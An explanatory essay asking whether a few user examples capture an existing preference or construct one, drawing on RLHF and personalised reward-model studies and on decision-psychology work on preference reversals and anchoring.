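# Whether a few examples capture what a user values or create it

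## What it means to state a preference by example

Few-shot preference specification means telling an AI system what one wants by giving it a few labelled, ranked or written examples. A language model, which has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, uses the examples to infer how well any new behaviour would suit the person who gave them. Its judgments are then used to train or steer an agent that acts for that person. Until recently, anyone who wanted unusual behaviour from a learning system had to write a formula for it or label hundreds of cases, whereas now three to twenty examples may be enough.

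Stating a preference by example assumes that the person already has a preference for the examples to capture. Psychologists and economists have long disputed this assumption. Some think people answer questions about their preferences by consulting ones they already hold, while others think people construct an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If the second view is right, a system that treats three examples as evidence of its user's goal may be pursuing a goal that the request for examples created.

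Several such systems already exist. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) compile a brief instruction and about 20 judgments of the form "this response is better than that one" into a written prompt, which steers a language model without changing it. Personalised reward models, the subject of *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), take a few of a user's past comparisons as part of their input and use them to score new responses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to everyday use. An AI interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should bargain. The company turned the answers into standing instructions for the agents, which then struck 186 real deals with one another while the employees watched.

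### A versatile negotiator

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) describes a new hire who wants an agent to negotiate for her. She wants it to be "versatile" because she hopes for a good relationship with the company. She has no formula for versatility, so she reads three sample negotiations, marks each one yes or no for whether the agent was versatile, and adds a short reason for each mark.

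The published samples come from a toy game in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In one round there is a hat worth 7 points to either player, a book worth 3 to Bob and nothing to Alice, and three balls worth a point each to Alice and nothing to Bob. Only the hat has value to both players. Suppose the new hire sees Alice ask for the hat and all the balls, then propose another split when Bob refuses. The new hire marks this sample yes and explains, "Alice changed her offer." In the next sample Alice repeats one demand until the talks fail, and the new hire marks it no.

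Training then proceeds without her. After each practice negotiation, a program assembles a prompt containing a description of the game, her marked examples, a text account of the new negotiation, and the question of whether Alice was versatile in it. The language model answers, the program converts yes to 1 and no to 0, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that 1s become more frequent.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, and *elicitation* is the procedure for asking about it, including the format, wording, order and examples shown. The new hire's marks are her *stated preference*. A *reward* is the number that a reinforcement-learning agent learns, by trial and error, to increase. Nobody has access to a reward that expresses exactly what the new hire wants, so the language model's 1s and 0s stand in for it as a *proxy reward*. The more established source of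 a proxy reward is a *reward model*, which engineers train on people's comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on reward models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the negotiation case, a prompted language model supplies the reward instead of a reward model, and three examples take the place of the comparison data.

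The new hire therefore gives marks and reasons based on what she has in mind, the language model infers a reward from them, and that reward shapes how the agent bargains. Her value can be lost along the way. She may think one negotiation barely versatile and another extremely versatile, but both get a yes, and any aspect of versatility that none of the three samples shows gets no mark.

The meaning of "versatile" can also change. Kwon and colleagues needed a standard for grading their agents, so they defined it as never making the same proposal twice. A new hire who cares about good relations may mean something closer to being willing to compromise. An agent that demands the hat and three balls, then the hat and two, then the hat and one, meets the researchers' definition even though it never offers to give up the hat.

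A user's examples can also convey traits she never asked for. The sample negotiations came from an agent that the researchers had trained only to win as many points as it could. If she picks examples of versatility from these samples, they show versatility as a greedy negotiator practices it, and may convey the greed as well.

An agent that follows an instruction may still not achieve what the instruction was for. Some employees in Anthropic's market asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, and others asked them to bargain hard. The agents were often good at adopting the style they were given, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. They also had no statistically significant effect on its price after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

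An engineer can compare the input and output for most of these steps. She can't do this for the first step, where the user's preference is turned into marks, because the marks are the only record of what the user had in mind.

### The choice model

Researchers usually cross that first step with an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B:

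P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, that the person attaches to A. When the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. A gap of one unit in A's favour raises it to 0.73, two units to 0.88, and three to 0.95. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each item has a positive "latent strength" p and the chance of choosing A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, then dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator, gives the equation above. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

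To infer scores from recorded choices, engineers adjust the reward model r to make those choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), summed over all the comparisons. A pair adds 0.69 to this sum if the model scores both options equally, and 0.13 if it scores the chosen option two units higher. The same method works for yes-or-no marks if we assume the person compares the sample A with a threshold t, so that the probability of a yes depends on r(A) − t.

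Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to deep reinforcement learning by having people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They treated the reward as a "latent factor" that explains the person's judgments. Because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of preferring either clip between 0.05 and 0.95, however much the clips differ in reward. When a person reported being unable to compare two clips, the researchers left that pair out of the data, so the answer had no influence on the learned reward.

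The equation assumes that each person has a score for each option before anyone asks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this formally: a reward function exists for which the equation holds for every prompt and every pair of responses. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which applies the model to single users, also makes the assumption explicit, saying that one can derive a reward from preferences if one assumes that the reward generated them. Kwon and colleagues do not fit such an equation, but they make the same assumption when they describe their users' examples as corresponding to "unknown, user-specific ground truth reward functions".

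This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the score r(A) depends only on A. The formula has no term for the wording of the question, the order of the samples, or what else the person has just seen. Lambert notes a related problem: reinforcement learning assumes a fixed number for a given input, but people's preferences drift with experience and may shift as they label many items in a row.

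A good fit can't vindicate the assumption either, because the fitting procedure returns scores wherever the answers came from. If the new hire invented a standard while reading the first sample and applied it faithfully to the others, a model could fit her marks perfectly. Some patterns of answers would count against the assumption. For example, if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores could reproduce all three as her likelier choices, because the gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. But three separate yes-or-no marks can't form such a cycle, because they don't compare the samples with one another.

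*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions in RLHF: that each person has a preference over the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The third doesn't apply when a user gives her own examples. This is an advantage because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a score that depends on the pooling method, not a neutral "human preference". The other two assumptions remain, and only three answers now support them.

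### Two invariances and three umpires

If the scores exist before the question, then two ways of asking for the same thing should produce the same ranking. Decision theorists split this requirement in two, and one part, *procedure invariance*, concerns the method of asking. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012), a reissue of a 1988 article by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, defines it as the principle that equivalent procedures for assessing preferences should produce the same preference order. The model is physical measurement, where the heavier of two objects is the same whether one puts them on opposite pans of a balance or weighs each alone on a sliding scale. Likewise, the same negotiation should rank first whether the new hire compares negotiations in pairs or rates each from 1 to 10.

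*Description invariance* requires that a person's preference stay the same however the options are described. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman show it failing in a choice between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Both groups were told that nobody dies during radiation therapy, but that fewer of its patients are alive after five years. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survivors and 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. For the new hire, the equivalent would be reading in a transcript summary that Alice "gave up two balls" rather than that she "kept the hat and a ball".

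Procedure invariance also fails, most famously in preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Either kind of failure shows that at least one of the answers doesn't accurately reflect an underlying score. It doesn't settle whether such a score exists, since two thermometers can disagree about a patient who does have a temperature.

Tversky and Richard Thaler used three baseball umpires in 1990 to illustrate three views of what people do when they state their values. *The Construction of Preference*, by Slovic, uses the passage as its epigraph. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The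 third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", meaning that people commonly make their values when asked about them.

The choice model fits the first umpire's view because it assumes a true score with some noise around it. Christiano and colleagues also give a stricter definition that fits the second umpire's view, in which a reward function generates a person's preferences only if she always prefers the higher-scoring clip. In the third umpire's view, the equation can still summarise a set of answers, but r describes the session in which the person gave them.

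If the first umpire is right about the new hire, her marks are noisy readings of an *inherent preference*, a fairly stable liking that does not depend on how the question is asked, and more examples will improve the estimate of it. If the second is right, her three marks contain no error, and the only worry is whether the language model extracts the right rule from them. If the third is right, she has a *constructed preference*, which she formed while answering. Three different samples might have given her a different idea of versatility, and asking for thirty would settle that idea without bringing it closer to what she wanted beforehand. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence supported the third umpire. Slovic agrees, but confines the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The bargaining style of an agent one has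 never used seems to fit that description.

### Repeatable, already there, worth acting on

Three questions about the new hire's marks are easy to confuse: whether she would give the same marks again, whether they match a preference she had before anyone asked for them, and whether the agent should act on them.

A user with stable preferences can still give different answers when asked to make the same close comparison twice. Suppose the choice model describes her exactly, her scores never change, and two negotiations are one unit apart on her scale. She picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73 each time, so two independent answers agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. If the negotiations are two units apart, the probability of agreement rises to 0.79.

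Repeating a question can also mislead when the answers stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator's consistent answers reflect a real preference, but not the one the question was meant to measure. The new hire might likewise settle on a meaning for "versatile" during the first sample and give the same marks a week later because she remembers it.

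Whether an agent should act on a preference is a separate question from whether the user already had it, as two episodes from Anthropic's market show. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The agent read the employee's existing taste very accurately, but the purchase was probably a mistake. Another employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that would bargain like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When the interviewer asked how dramatic this should be, Rowan said it should be really dramatic. Rowan probably had no view on this before being asked, but the agent probably still should not have ignored the answer.

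A more serious version of the second episode occurs in medicine. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while a physician explains the options for informed consent, the physician is helping to create the preference that will guide treatment. MacLean asks physicians to do this knowingly and without domination, in a longer conversation than usual. He does not conclude that they should disregard what patients say. The designer of a system that asks for three examples and then trains an agent on them takes on part of the physician's role, usually with a much shorter conversation.

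## The case that a few examples are enough

Agents trained from a handful of examples often do what the examples call for, and a model that has seen a few of a person's choices can predict others better than chance. These results are strong evidence that a language model can recover a goal from as little information as a short conversation provides, if the goal exists. Whether they also show that the goal existed before anyone asked for examples depends on where the preferences in each test came from.

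### One example and a reason

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, without retraining it. They gave it only a prompt with the same four parts as in the new hire's case: the task, the examples, the latest behaviour and the question. GPT-3's yes or no became the agent's reward. Rarely, it gave neither answer, and the program skipped that round of training.

Their simplest test was the Ultimatum Game. One player, the Proposer, receives a sum of money and offers the other, the Responder, a share of it. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers they find unfair, and they differ on what is unfair. The researchers wrote five rules for refusing offers, such as refusing anything below 30% of the money, anything below 60%, or any split that isn't equal. They trained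 agents to play the Responder according to each rule.

For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network on the same examples by supervised learning, the ordinary way to train a model on labelled cases. With ten marked offers, the network and GPT-3 did about equally well. With only one, the network's accuracy fell, while GPT-3's stayed high as long as the mark came with a short reason. On average, GPT-3's labels agreed with the researchers' rule 91% of the time, compared with 67% for the network's. Removing the reason from the single example cut GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 points and the accuracy of the resulting agents by about 29.

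Suppose a user marks the refusal of a 20% offer as correct. That mark fits someone who wants at least 30% just as well as someone who wants at least 60%, so only the user's reason can distinguish the two.

The negotiation game is harder because each example is a whole conversation. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 three labelled negotiations, with reasons, for each of four styles. Besides versatility, the styles were stubbornness (repeating the same proposal), competitiveness (finishing with more points than Bob) and being a push-over (finishing with fewer). GPT-3 labelled 90% of new negotiations correctly, compared with 50% for the supervised network. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the right style in 80% of tests, compared with 33% for agents trained on the network's labels. Agents trained on the researchers' own rules did so in 84%, so using three examples instead of the rule lowered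 the success rate by only four points. The network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3.

Versatility, the new hire's goal, was an odd case because most of the negotiations in training were not versatile. The network learned to answer no 96% of the time, which made its labels about as accurate as GPT-3's. But the agent trained on those labels did much worse, because an agent has little to learn from when nearly every label is no.

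GPT-3's labels also stayed fairly accurate when the researchers changed the prompt. For the stubborn style, its accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms such as "headstrong" and "froward", and 93% when they used different sample negotiations. Accuracy fell to 79% when they changed or omitted the reasons, still well above the supervised network's 58%. Examples were sometimes unnecessary for well-known goals. In simple two-player games, asking only for the greatest total welfare or for equal rewards was enough to train agents that always chose a correct outcome.

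Ten people then tried the method. Each chose a style from the researchers' list of four or invented one, without seeing the researchers' definitions. Four people wanted gentle styles such as polite or considerate, four wanted tougher ones such as stubborn or ambitious, and two wanted a versatile style. They looked through ten negotiations, picked three, marked each one yes or no, and gave a reason. The researchers trained one agent on each person's marks and another on the same examples with the marks swapped. Each person then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated how well they matched the chosen style, from 1 to 5. The agents trained on the real marks averaged 3.72, and those trained on the swapped marks averaged 1.56.

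### Writing samples and videos

A user can't convey much about how she likes an email to sound by answering yes or no. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, therefore asked for demonstrations, which are finished samples of what the user wants. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the user prefers her own text to anything the model currently writes, so a few emails can yield many comparisons. The model writes its own versions of each email, and training treats each one as worse than the user's. The improved model then writes new versions, and the process repeats, with earlier attempts also treated as worse than later ones.

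The researchers first tested DITTO on texts by 20 authors, with GPT-4 judging which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. On emails and blog posts, two demonstrations improved the results by about 5% over one, and three improved them by 11.9%. Seven demonstrations raised the improvement only to 15.4%.

They also recruited 16 people, who wrote two emails for each of two tasks and could edit or ignore a GPT-4 draft. The participants later compared different systems' emails for two other tasks, without knowing which system wrote which. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. GPT-4 with the participant's four emails in its prompt won 51.6%, and GPT-4 following instructions that the participant had written and refined won 46.9%. One of the researchers also marked 500 pairs of model outputs, but training on those pairs worked less well than DITTO did with four of that researcher's emails.

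Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, similarly reduced the feedback needed to train simulated robots. In their method, in-context preference learning, a language model writes code for six possible reward functions, and the researchers train an agent on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst, and the language model uses those choices to write six more. Five rounds take 49 comparisons. Yu and colleagues first had a computer make the choices according to each task's official score. An ant-like robot reached a score of 12.0 this way, while the best older method reached 8.5 after 15,000 comparisons.

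Five volunteers then replaced the computer on five of the tasks, and the results were mostly similar or slightly worse. The ant scored 11.1. A humanoid robot scored 8.4, compared with 9.2 when the computer chose and 8.3 when the language model got no feedback.

In the most interesting trial, which had no official score, the goal was to make a humanoid jump "like a real human". In the first round, the volunteer chose an agent that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor over one that got off the ground by lifting one leg. Later rounds produced a humanoid that bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. The first volunteer clearly had some idea of a human jump before seeing the videos, but nearly everyone shares that idea, which makes it easier to convey than a personal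 taste in negotiators.

### Predicting people the system has never met

Personalised reward models face a harder problem, since they have to score responses for a particular user, often a new one. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent each user's reward as a weighted sum of two scoring functions that all users share:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and only the weights w₁ and w₂ are specific to the individual user. Training on many users' choices produces the two functions and good starting values for the weights. A new user's examples only have to adjust these two weights, so a few examples can be enough.

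Cai and colleagues tested this on two datasets of real people's choices. In PRISM, participants talked with language models and said which responses they preferred. The researchers used 1,287 participants, with about six conversations each. In Reddit TLDR, 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, the researchers trained a model on half the people, then adapted it to each remaining person with a few examples and tested it on the rest of that person's choices. It correctly predicted 65.2% of choices on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit TLDR, compared with 64.2% and 67.8% for a single model that ignored who was choosing.

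The gains are much larger when the users are simulated. *Using Context Is Not Enough* introduces a method that temporarily writes a user's comparisons into some of the reward model's weights. The method needs only four comparisons per user, but all three benchmarks in the paper use simulated users. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds two more types. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different mixture of ten existing reward models. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two language models tested.

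| Benchmark | Whose choices | Examples per user | One model for everyone | Personalised model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,287 real people | about three conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 real annotators | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| UF-P-2 | 2 simulated types | 4 comparisons | 49.9% | 75.4% | *Using Context Is Not Enough* |
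| UF-P-4 | 4 simulated types | 4 comparisons | 58.4% | 64.0% | *Using Context Is Not Enough* |
| PersonalLLM | 120 simulated users | 4 comparisons | 48.8% | 61.3% | *Using Context Is Not Enough* |

Personal examples add about 25 points on UF-P-2 and one point on PRISM. Part of the difference probably comes from the design of the tests. A single model for everyone does no better than chance on UF-P-2, as one would expect if the two types of user disagree on most test pairs. Real people agree more often, so a shared model predicts many of their choices, and personal examples can improve the predictions less.

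Averages also hide the people for whom the method fails. For the worst-served tenth of new users in PRISM, a version of Cai and colleagues' model predicted only about 38% of choices correctly, which is below chance. Part of this is bad luck, since each participant supplied only a few conversations for testing and some users will always score lowest. But users have no obvious way to know whether they are in this group.

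Other recent work supports the claim that a few examples can be enough. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled responses. Among eight methods tested on four benchmarks, it had the highest average accuracy for both familiar and new users. The benchmarks include real choices from Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how well language models predict individual people's judgments, one example was significantly worse than four or eight, but eight were no better than four. The kind of example had a more robust effect than the number. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that worked with different numbers of examples, although its developers had tuned it with only one at a time.

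*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) falls between studies of real users and studies of simulated ones. It starts from 2,830 users' questions, each with a list of points that the user's ideal answer should cover. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that covered the points and one that avoided them, and human annotators checked both. Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate reward model, picking the response that covered the points 75.94% of the time without any information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally made reward models less accurate. The users never compared the responses, so accuracy here measures agreement with the list of points, which may not match what the user would have chosen.

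### What a correct prediction can prove

Kwon and colleagues' main experiments had no user. The researchers decided what the true preference was, wrote or selected examples that expressed it, and counted a label as accurate when it matched that preference. The simulated choices in the robot experiments, UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM work the same way. Such tests are valuable because they measure exactly whether a model can recover a known goal from a few examples, but they can't show whether people have goals of this kind, because the researchers supplied the goals.

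The ten-person pilot involved real users, but it compared each agent only with its opposite. Someone who asks for a considerate negotiator will rate it above an inconsiderate one whether she has valued consideration all her life or picked the word a minute ago. The pilot also measured how well the agents matched the chosen style, not whether she would want either of them to negotiate her salary. A more demanding test would have compared each agent with one trained on the style's name alone, or on the marks of another person who chose the same style.

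Still, the pilot does establish that the marks made a difference, which can't be taken for granted. *Using Context Is Not Enough* examined small reward models that receive a user's past comparisons in their prompt. The researchers reversed some of the labels in those comparisons so that the user's preference between two new responses should also have reversed. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Including the comparisons did raise one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but the models seem to have relied on clues such as what the user had asked about before, and largely ignored which responses the user liked. The researchers' own method did better, changing its prediction in about 78% of cases.

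Swapping users is a better test of personalisation than swapping labels. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores a person's held-out choices with a reward fitted to that person, then with one fitted to a randomly chosen other person, and treats the difference in accuracy as the gain from personalisation. When *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gave each user someone else's fitted parameters or examples, the quality of the responses that the models selected changed by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 1. This shows that a system can take in a user's examples and perform well even though almost none of its performance depends on that user. The users may still have differed, because overlap with a reference text may be a poor measure of what they cared about.

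Even a large personal gain would leave a deeper problem. Suppose a person's score for an option, when she answers in a particular format, is the sum of two parts:

s(A) = v(A) + f(A)

Here v(A) is how much she liked A before anyone asked, and f(A) is whatever the procedure adds, which might be a standard she invented during the task or a habit of picking the longer response. Researchers fit a model to half of her answers and test it on the other half. Both halves follow s, so a model that learns s from the first half could predict every answer in the second, even if v were zero for every option. Held-out accuracy therefore measures reliability, meaning how consistent her answers are with one another. Like a good fit to the examples themselves, it can't show that she had the preference before she was asked.

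A good reply is that if people had nothing stable to consult, it would be hard to explain how a model can predict choices it has never seen, about responses that differ from those in the examples. This rules out the most extreme form of scepticism. If every answer were a coin toss, no method could beat 50% in the long run, but Cai and colleagues' model predicted real people's choices with 65% and 70% accuracy.

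However, a model that knew nothing about the person came within one or two points of the personalised one, so most of that success comes from people agreeing with each other. This agreement is some evidence that preferences exist before the question is asked, because people who have never met are unlikely to invent the same standard independently. But they all answered in the same format, which can push everyone in the same direction, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The agreement also doesn't help the new hire much, because she is giving examples to get something a typical negotiator wouldn't do.

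The small personal gain doesn't show that individual tastes are weak, either. Under the choice model, when two responses are one unit apart, someone who knew a person's scores exactly would predict only 73% of her choices correctly. If many of the test pairs are close, a model that gets 70% right may have little room to improve, and any instability in the PRISM ratings would lower the limit further. The data could mean that current methods barely detect people's stable individual tastes, or that there is little stable individual taste to detect.

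The choices in these tests were also usually not made later than the examples. Cai and colleagues, for instance, split each person's existing answers in two. They acknowledge that their method assumes preferences stay fixed, that existing benchmarks mostly record preferences at a single point in time, and that they did not test what happens when a model trains on the learned rewards. The Reddit annotators had each labelled about 3,750 pairs, so they had plenty of time to develop a standard for judging summaries, which few of them can have needed before.

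The reply is strongest when the test uses a different format from the original examples, as it did for Shaikh and colleagues' 16 participants. They expressed their preferences by writing and editing, and the test was a blind choice between emails on other tasks. If their standard had arisen only from comparing pairs of emails, it could not have shaped the samples they wrote beforehand. They also edited GPT-4's drafts heavily, by 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no edits and 1 means a complete rewrite, which is hard to explain if they had no view about how their emails should sound. The 20 authors wrote their texts even earlier, before the study existed, but a way of writing is a habit, and nobody asked them which texts they preferred.

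The email study did not test a model trained on another participant's emails. GPT-4's versions were full of stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well". If most of the 16 participants simply disliked phrases like that, a model trained on four emails from a stranger might have served them almost as well as one trained on their own.

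## The case that preferences are made in the asking

The email study was unusual because it asked people for their preferences in one way and tested them in another. Psychologists have run a stricter version of this test since the 1960s, asking the same people about the same options in two formats. The two formats often produce different rankings, in the direction the researchers predicted. Much of the evidence that people construct preferences while answering comes from these experiments.

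### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people gave the most weight to the chances of winning and losing when they chose between gambles or rated their attractiveness, but to the amounts of money when they named a price. They reasoned that they could therefore design two bets so that the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

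Slovic describes how they tried this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. One bet was fairly safe and the other was a long shot:

- **Safer bet:** an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each player chose between them and later stated the lowest price at which she would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

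Since 87% and 88% are nearly the same, a player's choice barely predicted which bet she would price higher. Carelessness can't explain the reversals, because random slips would produce them in both directions. If half the players chose each bet, the figures imply that only about one in ten of those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher.

Such answers can lose a person money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but thinks the safer bet is worth 8 chips and the long shot 12. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call a person in this position a *money pump*. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants stuck to their answers anyway and kept losing money.

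The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this threatened their theory of choice, and in 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Their list of 13 criticisms and possible flaws included the possibility that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott added incentives, controlled for income and question order, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted. Another economist, Reilly, made them somewhat less common by putting the money participants stood to lose on a desk in front of them. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

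In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman investigated two possible explanations. One was that people's preferences were *intransitive*, meaning that they ran in a circle: a person might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. The other was a failure of procedure invariance, in which the price a person states for a bet differs from the smallest sum she would choose over it.

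To distinguish these, the researchers also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between the prices they had given the two bets. For the player who priced the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, the sum might be 10. If her prices are accurate, she will choose the long shot over 10 chips and 10 chips over the safer bet, so her preferences are circular. If she takes the 10 chips instead of the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safer bet instead of the 10 chips, she has underpriced the safer bet.

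Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Most of these people chose consistently, and their inconsistency appeared only when the researchers compared their choices with the prices they gave. A system that collects a few examples in one format would miss it.

### Why choices and prices disagree

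Slovic and his colleagues offer two explanations. The first, *scale compatibility*, is that a feature of an option has more influence when it is expressed in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people who price an attractive bet tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. If this is right, prizes that aren't money should cause fewer reversals. When the researchers offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

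The same thing happens when no chance is involved. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. When people stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% put a higher price on the later one.

The second explanation is the *prominence effect*, in which the most important feature counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In one problem, 67% of people choosing between two highway safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. If someone said the more expensive programme would match the other only at a price below its actual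 $55 million, they must have preferred the other programme at the actual price. By this reasoning, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

A choice needs only a good reason, and saving more lives is a very good one. Filling in the missing number requires an exchange rate between lives and money, which is harder to work out and defend. Researchers found a similar pattern when they asked about cleaner air and a computer upgrade, where 41% of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

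Slovic rejects defending inherent preferences on the grounds that choices show what people want and pricing distorts it. He notes that the word "overpricing" doesn't imply that the choice was the true preference. The prominence effect supports him, because it suggests that choosing has its own bias. If a person's exchange rate between lives and money depends on whether she is choosing or matching, we can't treat either answer as the neutral one.

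People may still have had preferences beforehand. Someone may have cared about both lives and money for years without settling how much of one she would give up for the other. Slovic takes a similar view, that people assemble such preferences using shortcuts, such as relying on the most important feature or ignoring whatever the options have in common, rather than reading them off a "master list". The new hire probably cares about both her salary and her relationship with the company, but she may construct the exchange rate between them while marking her three negotiations.

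### A price from a social security number

Preference reversals come from changing the format. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec kept the format the same and changed an irrelevant number that people saw first, which psychologists call an *anchor*.

Their first experiment took place in a business school class, where 55 students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price and said whether she would buy each product for that amount. She then stated the most she would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something. If the second answer counted, a random device set the price, and a student bought the product only if her stated maximum was at least that high. Her maximum affected whether she bought but not what she paid, so she had no reason to misstate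 it.

The table shows the average maximum price for four of the products.

| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits would pay about $56 for the keyboard, and those with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Each student's prices were consistent with one another, even though the high-digit students would pay more for the trackball than the low-digit students would for the keyboard. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*: an irrelevant cue sets the first valuation, and later ones are consistent with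 it.

They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her range doesn't settle whether to buy the ordinary wine for $25, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. That answer becomes a precedent, so the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her too, and any price she later states for either bottle has to be consistent with it.

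The other five experiments used unpleasant experiences, mostly a high-pitched noise played through headphones. A noise has no market price to remember, and people can hear a sample before deciding how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. In the second experiment, 132 participants heard 30 seconds of the noise. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no anchor. Over nine rounds, the participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

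People who had seen the high anchor asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had seen the low one asked for 40. Everyone asked for more when the sound was longer, and the ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in every group. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even as participants gained experience with the sound.

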